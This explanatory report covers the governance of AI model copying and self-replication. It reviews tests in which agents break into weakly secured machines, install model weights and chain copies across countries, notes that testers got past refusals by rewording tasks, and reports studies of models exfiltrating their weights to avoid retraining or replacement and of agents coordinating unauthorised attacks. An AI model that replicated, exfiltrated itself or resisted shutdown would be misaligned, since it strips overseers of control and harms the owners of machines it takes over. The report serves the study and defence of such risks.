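# Governing the self-replication and copying of AI models without a central enforcer

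## How AI models are copied, and what it means to have no central enforcer

Governing AI copying means deciding who may hold a copy of an AI model, where that copy may run, and how to keep copies from multiplying beyond anyone's control. The subject has become pressing because developers now publish some very capable models for anyone to download, and because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have set up working copies of themselves in tests. No authority can impose a rule on everyone who holds a copy, and nobody can shut down every copy.

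### Why copying costs so little

The AI models behind today's chatbots and agents consist mainly of weights, which are numbers learned in training. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The weights can then stay fixed. Running a trained model, which is called inference, takes far less hardware than training it.

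A model's weights do nothing on their own. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is a program that keeps the agent running. It turns the model's output into actions, such as opening a file or sending a request, and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to other services. Both are ordinary software and much smaller than the weights. A working copy of an agent therefore needs the weights, this software and a machine with enough memory to run them, and the machine is usually the hardest to get.

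Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, though some are larger. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026. Those weights fit on a portable hard drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer them in about three and a half hours. Whoever copies them pays for storage and bandwidth but not for training.

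Most people don't have the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3. The chips in AI data centres commonly hold between 0.1 and 0.3 terabytes of memory each, so a file that size fills between five and sixteen of them, while a good graphics card in a home computer can hold about a fiftieth of it. Smaller open models do fit on one machine. A person who can run a single instance is still nowhere near able to serve millions of customers, so a copier gets the model's abilities without the developer's scale.

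Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so training is easier to control. A rule about training has to cover a fairly small number of very large data centres, while a rule about inference has to cover every cluster of a few chips, anywhere. Barnett therefore concludes that governments would do far better to prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model than to contain one afterwards. Barnett's paper aims to preserve the option of restraining AI development, and readers with other aims may discount its policy advice, but its estimates of computing power don't depend on that aim. Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. The estimates Barnett collects put the reduction at anywhere from threefold to sixtyfold a year, so any forecast of how long training will stay out of most developers' reach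 is unreliable.

### Lawful download, theft and self-replication

Most copying of AI models is legal. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whereas customers can use a closed model only through the developer's paid interface (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3 on a public website, and in November 2026 it did the same with a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The conditions on such releases can be minimal. Willison recalls that the licence for the earlier Kimi K2 added one requirement to a standard permissive licence, which was that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, had to display the model's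 name. This requirement does not limit the number of copies.

The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on its combined index of capability. Even if a developer keeps a closed model's file perfectly secure, anyone may therefore be able to copy a model of similar overall ability within a few months.

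Closed weights can also be stolen or leaked. Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of weights from where their owner keeps them, whether by a person or an AI system. Barnett points out that ordinary training makes this harder to prevent, because developers run many instances of the weights on different hardware and save many intermediate versions. Staff can reach those copies much more easily than outsiders can. Once a leaked file has been downloaded thousands of times, the authorities no longer have a limited group to approach. They might still be able to intervene if only a limited group has the file, though they would struggle to confirm that nobody in the group had passed it on.

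In self-replication, an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) specifies that the copy must include the weights, the application code and the software environment in which they run. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adds a stricter test for counting a population of agents, under which a new member counts only if it is active and can help add further members. Moving a file or restarting a system does not qualify. Idle weights on a disk are a security problem, but they make no more copies until a person or another system runs them.

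Crawley and Tanaka also list several ways agents could increase their numbers, some much easier to stop than others. Agents might use stolen credentials to run more instances through a company's paid interface, but the company still holds the weights and can cancel the credentials. They might instead take over someone else's computers and install an open-weight model there, or move their own weights to an outside server. The original developer has no control over the new copy in either case. Installing an open-weight model on a hijacked computer combines a lawful release with an unlawful takeover, and better security around closed weights would not prevent it.

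### Capability and propensity

Testing whether an AI system can copy itself (capability) requires a different experiment from testing whether it would try to if it had the chance but no instruction (propensity). To measure capability, researchers tell an agent to replicate and see whether it succeeds. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) shows that some models can. To measure propensity, researchers give the agent a different task and watch what it does. In one scenario from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, agents maintain a service while an automatic process periodically shuts parts of it down to reclaim resources, which gives the agents a reason to replicate even though no one has told them to.

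A model that is capable of replicating itself but has no propensity to do so is reasonably safe in the hands of a careful developer. That lack of propensity offers much less assurance once the weights are public, because anyone who has them can tell the model to replicate, or retrain it until it does so readily. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) includes among the threats a person who deliberately releases self-replicating agents beyond the reach of the original developer's safeguards. For open-weight models, capability is therefore the property to monitor.

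### Two things that are missing

A central enforcer is either an authority that can compel everyone who holds a technology or a single point from which someone could switch off every copy. AI copying has neither, for different reasons.

The lack of a central enforcer is a legal and political problem, because states make rules for their own territory and a copy of a model works equally well outside it. Barnett argues that restraint therefore has to be global, since a catastrophically dangerous system developed in any jurisdiction threatens all the others. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that every AI agent register any agent it creates at the moment of creation, that a responsible person bear liability for unregistered copies, and that registered agents report any unregistered ones they encounter. It concedes that none of these measures prevents someone from copying an open-weight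 model onto hardware outside the scheme. They do limit what such a copy can obtain from registered agents, which is a real but smaller benefit.

A developer has the technical means to stop a model that runs only on its own servers. Reid and colleagues describe how this control is lost as agents spread to systems run by others. An organisation can halt every agent in a system that it alone governs, but on a shared platform it has to rely on agreed rules. On the open internet they find an "absence of convening authority", meaning that no party can enforce shutdown across everyone's deployments. They also describe the prospect, not yet seen at scale, of a population of agents that copies itself, obtains computing power and outlives its original task. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, similarly argue that monitoring a company's interface or shutting down its servers stops working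 once a system can reliably replicate elsewhere. Barnett cites a RAND study of last resorts, which include disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and attempting to shut down the internet's infrastructure, and doubts that even these would suffice.

The ability to shut a model down and legal authority over states can exist separately. A company with a closed model can switch it off but has no authority over any state. If thousands of people had downloaded a model, even a world government with full legal powers would still have to find the copies one by one. Without a central enforcer, courts, cloud companies, network operators and the owners of individual machines can still enforce rules within the areas they control, but the gaps between those areas make governance difficult.

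### The weakest link

Keeping a dangerous model's weights from spreading is what economists call a weakest-link problem, because the worst performer sets the outcome for everyone. If 100 laboratories hold the weights and agree never to pass them on, but one posts them online, the result is soon much the same as if none had agreed. By contrast, if 99 of 100 similar factories keep an agreement to stop dumping waste in a river, the dumping falls by 99 per cent.

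With enough holders, at least one is likely to lapse, even if each is careful. If each of the 100 holders has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the weights safe for a year, and their lapses are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With only five such holders, it would be about 95 per cent. Raising each holder's reliability to 99.9 per cent increases the chance to about 90 per cent for 100 holders, but for 1,000 holders it is still only about 37 per cent.

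The harm from a single failure depends on the model. Grey and Segerie argue that when many people have a tool capable of catastrophe, one person may be enough to cause it. For a model whose worst use is writing spam, one more holder changes little. A lone release of self-replicating agents might also die out if owners and defenders shut copies down faster than new ones appear. The weakest-link problem is therefore most severe for rules against publishing or leaking dangerous weights. It is milder for rules about how holders use a model on their own premises, because each holder who complies removes some of the harm.

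### Comparisons from biology, and where they fail

Biologists and diplomats have dealt for longer with replicators, which are things whose copies can make further copies. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. People assessing a gene drive must judge a release they may be unable to reverse, much as a developer must before publishing a model's weights. Molecular confinement builds limits into an organism so that it cannot persist or spread beyond a chosen place, population or time. Invasive species programmes try to keep new species out and, when that fails, choose between eradication, which means removing every member, and holding the numbers down. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate to check compliance.

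Some differences between AI models and living things make copying easier to govern, and others make it harder. One that helps is that files do not mutate by accident. Organisms vary because genes recombine and are copied with errors, but *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) observes that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems". A copied file is either identical to the original or detectably damaged, so a limit built into a model will not wear away through random error over many generations, as a genetic limit might.

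People and agents can, however, edit copies on purpose. Cadotte gives the example of a coding agent that might split a large job among several copies of itself. Every copy starts with the instructions and notes of the agent that made it, and may then rewrite them. Biologists would call this inheritance Lamarckian, after the old theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses the same word for learned improvements that later models or agents inherit. Someone who holds a copy can remove a safeguard in one step, without waiting for a chance mutation, and the altered version can then be copied as exactly as the original.

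An AI copy's habitat can also be changed overnight, unlike a mosquito's, because the copy runs on a machine whose owner can install a security patch, wipe the disk or cut the power. Cadotte draws on models of computer viruses to argue that containment depends on how quickly responders act compared with the rate of new infection. Owners are sometimes slow, and some will have installed the copy themselves and want to keep it.

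Writers disagree about how far the comparison with evolution holds. In April 2026 the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary publicised an article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warning that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) answered that evolution does not by itself make AI selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Farmers breed animals for docility, and developers can likewise choose which models to continue. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), which the same three researchers published in a scientific journal, addresses a similar objection from the philosopher Maarten Boudry. It argues that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers judge a complex system by its behaviour and can miss rare catastrophic failures. It accepts that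 the self-copying seen so far is not a consequence of evolution, but argues that such copying opens the way to evolution outside human control.

Their case for urgency rests on the precautionary principle and, in their own word, "intuition", more than on any observed evolving population. Cadotte, who shares much of their concern, leaves the timing open and says the matter would be settled by evidence that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. But a program that never changes can still spread, as many computer worms have. The dispute matters mainly for how long a control would last, because if copies vary and pass on their differences, the population would come to consist of those the control had failed to stop.

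## What tests of AI self-replication have shown

Before a population of copies can spread, let alone evolve, at least one AI system must be able to set up a working copy of itself. Researchers have tested for this ability since at least 2023. Early tests left out most of the difficulties, and later tests included some of them. By October 2026, several models could complete the whole process against weak targets. How they would perform against well-defended machines is much less clear, because each test made some part of the task easier. Success rates are hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers gave the system at the start and what they counted as success.

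### Early tests

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that agents running on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, could copy themselves. Each model had about 70 billion weights. The team told the agents to replicate and counted a trial as a success if it ended with a separate, live copy. The Llama agent succeeded in half its trials and the Qwen agent in nine out of ten.

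These agents already had access to the place where the copy would go, so they didn't have to get past security or acquire hardware. The study mainly tested whether a model could find its own files, copy them, start them running and deal with errors on the way. The team described the result as crossing a red line, since several international statements on AI safety list self-replication as something no system should do. One objection is that an ordinary computer virus could also carry a model's weights, which would not be much of an achievement for the model. Copying is more worrying if the model's own abilities help it spread, for instance by getting into machines that a fixed program could not enter.

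In a follow-up in March 2025, the Fudan team tested 32 systems, and 11 succeeded in replicating themselves. One of the 11 had only 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer. Air and colleagues cite a 70 per cent success rate for another system, with 32 billion weights, and note that the agent again had direct access to the target.

RepliBench, which Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests the component skills of self-replication separately. Its 20 families of tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, installing them on new hardware, and keeping the copy running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families. RepliBench counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds, so these scores overstate how often the model succeeds on a single attempt. A model that succeeds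 in 7 per cent of attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52).

A model also has to succeed at every stage in turn. A model with a 50 per cent chance at each of four independent stages would get through all four about 6 per cent of the time. RepliBench tested each skill separately, so it could not show how often a model would complete the whole sequence.

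### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the stages of self-replication together. Their agent started on a machine that held a model's weights and the software needed to run them as an agent. The researchers told it to break into a second machine and install a working copy there, then left it alone. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered a request, whether or not it went on to replicate itself.

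The second machine was an easy target. The researchers had built its website with a single simple flaw and none of the defences that companies normally add, and the site held the kind of login details that real sites rarely expose. The machine also had the right chips and enough disk space, and the researchers told the agent which machine to attack.

The results below come from the first target. The refusals are runs in which the model declined the task.

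| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
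| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen3.5-122B, whose files the researchers had placed on the first machine, because they ran on company servers and could not reach their own weights. The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can break into a poorly secured machine and install another company's model. Only the Qwen results are self-replication in the strict sense. Opus 4.6's success rate would not carry over to the copies it installs, because they would have only the abilities of Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in 19 per cent of its own attempts.

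Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general capability by four months on average. If that lag also holds for self-replication, open-weight models about as good at it as Opus 4.6 would have appeared around the middle of 2026.

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring capability, but it raises some models' success rates considerably. GPT-5.4 refused more than half its runs, and counting those as failures would cut its success rate from 33 to 15 per cent. Refusals were also erratic. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 per cent of runs against the first target, none of the 114 against a second, and 78 per cent against a third stage of targets. The researchers could get past refusals by describing the task differently, without retraining the models.

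Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 have the same success rate, but they had only 48 and 36 runs respectively, so each true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent. The comparison is also uneven because the open-weight models handed the installation to a second agent, while the closed models did everything in a single session. Despite the small samples, the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance.

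That rise came almost entirely from better copying and installing. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and got a working reply in 2. Opus 4.5 also took control every time and transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but it got a working reply in only 6. The targets were too easy to show whether the newer models were better at breaking in. The experiment is good evidence that models are rapidly improving at setting up a model on an unfamiliar machine, but it is poor evidence of what would happen against a defended one.

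### Copies that make copies

Air and colleagues tested whether a copied model could go on to copy itself. They saved machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and set the copy to work on a new target. It produced another working copy in 9 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, and the rate at the next stage was 6 per cent. If each copy had one attempt and the attempts were independent, a complete chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001). An agent outside a test could keep trying, so the real odds would depend on how many attempts it got before somebody noticed.

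The researchers also ran a chain without saving and restarting anything. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It installed itself on a machine in the United States, and that copy installed another in Finland, which installed one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and the last copy was still able to continue when the researchers stopped it. The next target was lined up at each stage. This single completed chain proves that an unattended chain is possible, but it isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

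In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the first machine. In some, most often with Opus 4.6, it downloaded them from a public website, although nobody had suggested this. A site that hosts open weights could in principle block or record such downloads, but an agent that already has the weights can copy them without using the site.

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding targets. Even the smallest models in their test ran on a data-centre chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour, and only a small share of the servers on the internet have suitable chips. An agent would have to find servers that had such chips, were reachable and were badly secured, a search that the experiment did not include.

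Clark's *Import AI 467* describes a prototype computer virus that depends on the same kind of hardware. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow built it. The virus uses AI models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' own chips to work out how to infect more. Whoever released such a virus would not have to keep paying for its inference.

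### Spreading to cheap devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether AI models could spread through household gadgets, which are plentiful and often badly secured. Data-centre chips, by contrast, are scarce and valuable, and their owners have good reason to watch them. Zhou and Freeman work on the AI company Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities in AI models. Their post of 12 October 2026 combines several experiments, none of which shows a small model carrying out the whole process of self-replication.

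*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers bought 15 unbranded TV boxes for about 55 dollars each and ran Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion weights, by dividing it among them. No single box had enough memory for the model. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one. At that speed, an agent would need about a day and a half to finish a job that required writing 50,000 tokens. The experiment shows that cheap devices can run a fairly capable model very slowly, but because people set up the boxes, it doesn't show whether the model could have copied itself onto them without help.

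The researchers also estimated how much computing a large network of such devices could provide, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices, mostly TV boxes and routers, had more than 2 million members at its peak. If each group of 15 devices ran one copy of the model, the network could run about 133,000 copies at once. Their combined output would only match that of about 40 high-end data-centre chips, which is tiny by an AI company's standards. But defenders would have difficulty because the computing would be scattered among the homes of a great many people who didn't know they were hosting it.

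A smaller model would run faster but might not be capable enough to replicate. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a model with 1 billion weights on a cheap home computer, where it wrote about 13 tokens a second. It followed simple rules and passed six of eight checks, but it issued a command to a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices. A version with 4 billion weights did not fit in the available memory. This was an informal, one-evening test of household commands and involved no replication, but it shows the trade-off a small replicator would face. Models that fit on one cheap device tend to make mistakes, and replication has many steps where a mistake can end the attempt.

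A further experiment tested installation on unfamiliar hardware, the stage at which the older Claude models had failed in Palisade's study. Zhou and Freeman gave the task to a model with 9 billion weights. It got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, though the first agent in a series succeeded in only 45 per cent of attempts. When each agent left notes for its successors, later ones succeeded between 61 and 84 per cent of the time, as 量子位 reports. Nobody retrained the model in between, so the notes alone made the difference. This is the Lamarckian inheritance that writers on AI evolution have described. Advice from a much stronger model did not help, because the small model could not form the right questions.

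### The eight-device test and its critics

Only one of the Anthropic experiments tested spread from start to finish. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, cut them off from the internet and placed an AI agent on one of them. The agent's task was to find the others, copy itself to each and get a working model running there. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model that completed every stage. Smaller open-weight models could do many of the steps but failed to complete them in sequence.

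GLM-5.2 is far too large for a TV box, and it installed a different model, with 8 billion weights, on the devices. As with Claude in Palisade's study, a strong model installed a weaker one. The test therefore shows that current AI can spread a small model through a network of open devices, but not that a small model can spread itself. Five trials are also too few to measure the rate precisely.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, dismissed the result the next day. In remarks that Nolan quotes, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' software launched the agents, that they had told the agents to spread, and that the target devices required no password. He said the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what its title suggested.

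Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. Testers tell an agent to spread in order to measure whether it can, and a criminal would do the same, so that criticism applies only if someone treats the test as evidence of what AI systems do unprompted. The lack of passwords matters much more. It removed one of the hardest parts of the problem, so the result doesn't show how many real devices an agent could enter. The software that launched the agents also matters, because an agent replicating outside the test would have to bring or rebuild everything it needed.

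The researchers had conceded a good part of this. Saxton notes that they called the results an upper bound because of the open access, and quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) also mentioned that the tests were simplified and left out some security measures. Kurtzer's criticism is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that AI worms are already spreading through people's televisions, but the post makes the narrower claim that the separate pieces now exist and that small models are improving fast enough to put them together soon.

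That claim rests on Zhou and Freeman's forecast that models with up to 30 billion weights will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think small self-contained replicators may be possible soon after. Repeating the eight-device test with the newest small models would show whether they have caught up with GLM-5.2. Palisade's earlier results lend the forecast some support, since Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy and its successor of the same size did so in 13 per cent of runs.

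Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion weights, copied itself in Palisade's tests in May 2026, so the forecast may seem to have been fulfilled already. But the model installed itself on one server at a time, each with chips well suited to it, and 27 billion weights do not fit into 4 gigabytes of memory. To run on TV boxes, it would have to take over a group of them, divide itself among them and keep the group working while owners switched boxes off. Neither study tested whether a model could do this. A small model could match GLM-5.2 by the new year and still be some way from being able to keep itself running on cheap devices.

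Even then, Zhou and Freeman expect the spread to be slow, with the number of infected devices taking days to double. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's recommendation to make systems harder to infect while also preparing for replicators that are "here to stay".

### Whether models replicate without being told to

In all the experiments since RepliBench described so far, the agent had instructions to spread. Studies of propensity leave out those instructions, and their results vary widely with the situation.

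Zhang and colleagues reported the highest figures in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (September 2025). They gave agents ordinary work, such as keeping an online service running as demand rose and fell, and let them start more copies of themselves. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a marked tendency to make more copies than the work required when under pressure. An agent that does this wastes computing power and may be hard to supervise, but it has not broken into anything or escaped, since it is using powers it was given inside a system it was supposed to manage.

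The shutdown scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report of February 2026, is closer to a test of self-preservation. But an agent responsible for a service has good reason to replace parts that disappear. If it copies itself, it may be doing its job or trying to avoid shutdown, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which. The motive may not matter much to someone trying to limit the number of copies, since either one could produce too many.

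Other researchers have tested whether models try to take their own weights when given the chance. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in a comparison condition. In the same year, Meinke and colleagues found that some leading models occasionally tried to copy their weights elsewhere when they learned of plans to replace them. In both studies, the researchers gave the models a motive and an easy way to act on it.

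Without such prompting, the behaviour seems to be rare. The UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations between 2023 and 2025, although models' scores on its replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 per cent over the same period. This is consistent with the other results if models' propensity to replicate depends mainly on circumstances. The finding is reassuring about the models and situations the institute tested, but it is only weak evidence about agents with longer tasks and more freedom, which might copy themselves simply because it helps them get the work done.

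### Spread outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents an AI system spreading its own weights outside a test. In October 2026, after Palisade had shown that the necessary skills could be combined, Zhou and Freeman wrote that a full rogue replicator did not yet exist. The most likely explanation is that real targets are harder to find and break into than the ones researchers provide.

The lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it would be for a disease, where patients turn up at hospitals. A replicating agent leaves traces, including large file transfers and unexplained use of chips, but Air and colleagues point out that companies working with AI produce the same traces every day. They cite a median of 10 days for an organisation to detect an intrusion, while one of their agents needed between 30 and 60 minutes to make a copy. The owner of a TV box running a copy might notice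 only that it had become slow. A small outbreak could therefore die out unrecorded, and a larger one could spread considerably before anyone noticed.

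## When a population of copies grows and when it dies out

A population of AI copies grows only while new copies appear faster than old ones disappear. Copies disappear when owners wipe disks, cloud companies close accounts or stolen credentials expire. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka, of Harvard University and NTT Research, published a mathematical model of this balance. They call it a toy theory and don't offer it as a forecast for any real population. The model is useful because it shows which quantities determine whether a population grows or dies out, and defenders can change several of them.

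### Additions and losses

In the simplest version of the model, every copy works alone. The values in the last column below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | Number of active copies | 100 |
| q | Chance that one copy's attempt to add others succeeds | 0.15 |
| k | Average number of copies that a successful attempt adds | 2 |
| m | Share of existing copies that disappear during one interval | 0.1 |
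| τ | Length of an interval, which is the average duration of an attempt | 1 day |

(The paper writes k and m as the Greek letters kappa and mu.) During one interval, N copies make N attempts and a share q of them succeeds. The population gains kqN copies and loses mN, so its growth per interval is:

N(kq − m)

In the example, 100 copies make 100 attempts in a day. Fifteen attempts succeed and add two copies each, for 30 new copies, while 10 old copies disappear, so the population rises to 120. If additions and losses happen continuously, the population after t days is the starting number times e^(0.2t), so it doubles about every 3.5 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.2). On average, one copy would become a thousand in five weeks.

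Growth stops when kq equals m. In the example, that happens if losses rise to 0.3 a day or the success rate falls to 0.05. Ten independent copies grow or shrink at the same percentage rate as ten thousand, because the population size, N, multiplies additions and losses equally.

The success rates from Palisade's tests are not estimates of q, because q includes the chance of finding a suitable target.

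The equation also describes averages, and a single copy may die out by chance even when average growth is positive. *Stochasticity-induced stabilization in ecology and evolution* (2020), a theoretical study of populations in fluctuating conditions, finds that positive average growth gives a newcomer some chance of establishing itself but does not guarantee it. That chance can differ considerably between two populations with the same average growth. If additions and losses in the example happen to each copy at random, a lone copy and all its descendants die out a little under half the time. Ten copies on separate machines, with all their descendants, would die out less than once in a thousand times. An accidental escape of one copy could therefore die out under conditions in which a coordinated release of many would almost certainly spread.

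### Hardening machines and finding copies

Defenders can lower q by securing machines, lower k by limiting how much computing power one stolen account or hijacked server provides, and raise m by finding and removing copies. In the example, a copy survives for ten days on average and adds 0.3 copies a day, so it leaves three successors. To cut that number below one, defenders could make attempts less than a third as likely to succeed, or find copies in about three days instead of ten. Ten days is also the median detection time that Palisade cites.

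Measures that are each too weak to stop growth can stop it when combined. If better security reduced q from 0.15 to 0.09, or faster detection doubled m to 0.2, the population would still grow. With both changes, it would shrink slowly.

While a population is growing, hardening slows it more than removal does. Halving q in the example lengthens the doubling time from 3.5 days to about 14, while doubling m lengthens it only to 7. But hardening doesn't remove copies that are already running. If a perfect patch stopped all new copying when 1,000 copies were running, defenders who kept finding 10 per cent a day would need about ten weeks to get down to the last one. Copies whose owners want to keep them are also almost never lost, and they can reseed the rest of the population whenever defences weaken.

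### Collaboration creates a population threshold

Agents that share what they learn may succeed more often as their numbers rise. Crawley and Tanaka cite an incident that OpenAI reported in August 2026, in which its agents set up a message board inside the company's infrastructure. The agents used it to share what they had discovered about security flaws and to coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

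In the collaborative version of the model, all N copies work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). If it succeeds, each copy adds k new copies on average. The population therefore changes by N[k·p(N) − m] per interval, and it grows only if p(N) is greater than m/k.

To work out how p(N) rises with numbers, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through branching possibilities. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, but it resolves only a fixed fraction of the cases that are still failing. A larger group can explore more paths, with steeply diminishing returns. This gives:

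p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of known size N₀, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β).

In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 per cent of the time, but the population needs a 20 per cent success rate to grow. Collaboration helps very little (β = 0.035), so each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent. Even so, the success rate reaches 20 per cent at about 463 agents. Smaller populations shrink and larger ones grow, even though the individual agents are equally capable.

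Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. It is named after Warder Allee, who found with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Some gene drives have a comparable threshold, and biologists hope to use it to confine the drives.

In the example, 16 agents cannot sustain themselves, but the laboratory would be wrong to infer that 500 cannot. A small test would be enough if agents worked independently, because group size would not affect the growth rate. When agents collaborate, the test has to approach the size of the real deployment. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to enlarge groups gradually in controlled environments, measure how the success rate changes, and re-estimate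 the threshold for each generation of models. The threshold falls as models improve, because more capable agents need less help from one another.

A threshold can also help defenders. If copies can't sustain themselves in small numbers, defenders need only push the population below the threshold, and ordinary losses will eliminate the rest. Without a threshold, any surviving copy that can still find easy targets may restart the growth. The danger is that a release may start above the threshold, for example because someone launches a thousand agents at once.

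### How far to trust the model

The figure of 463 deserves little weight. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark that asks them to exploit known software flaws. β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With those values, the threshold in the example ranges from about 1,800 agents down to about 90. Each fit uses only three data points, which many other curves would match equally well, and the benchmark doesn't involve replication. Crawley and Tanaka treat the exercise as a consistency check, and they have not fitted the growth equation itself to any data.

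Groups may also work together less smoothly than the main model assumes. In one variant, agents duplicate some of each other's work, and the threshold rises to about 1,700. In another, overcrowding eventually reduces the group's output, and only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow. If a communication bottleneck caps what the group can achieve and collaboration helps too little, no population grows.

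Averages are more misleading here than in the independent case, because the whole group succeeds or fails together. If k is 0.5 and m is 0.1, the break-even success rate is again 20 per cent. A success then enlarges the population by 40 per cent and a failure shrinks it by 10 per cent, so one success and four failures leave it about 8 per cent smaller (1.4 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.92). The average over many such populations still stays level, because a few lucky ones grow enough to offset the decline of most others. With these numbers, a typical population would need about 1,900 agents to grow, roughly four times the published threshold.

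Assuming a constant loss rate is another simplification. A large population is easier to notice, so defenders may find its members sooner. Alternatively, it may overwhelm the defenders, who would then remove a smaller share of the copies. In that case, there would be a threshold population size even among copies that never collaborate.

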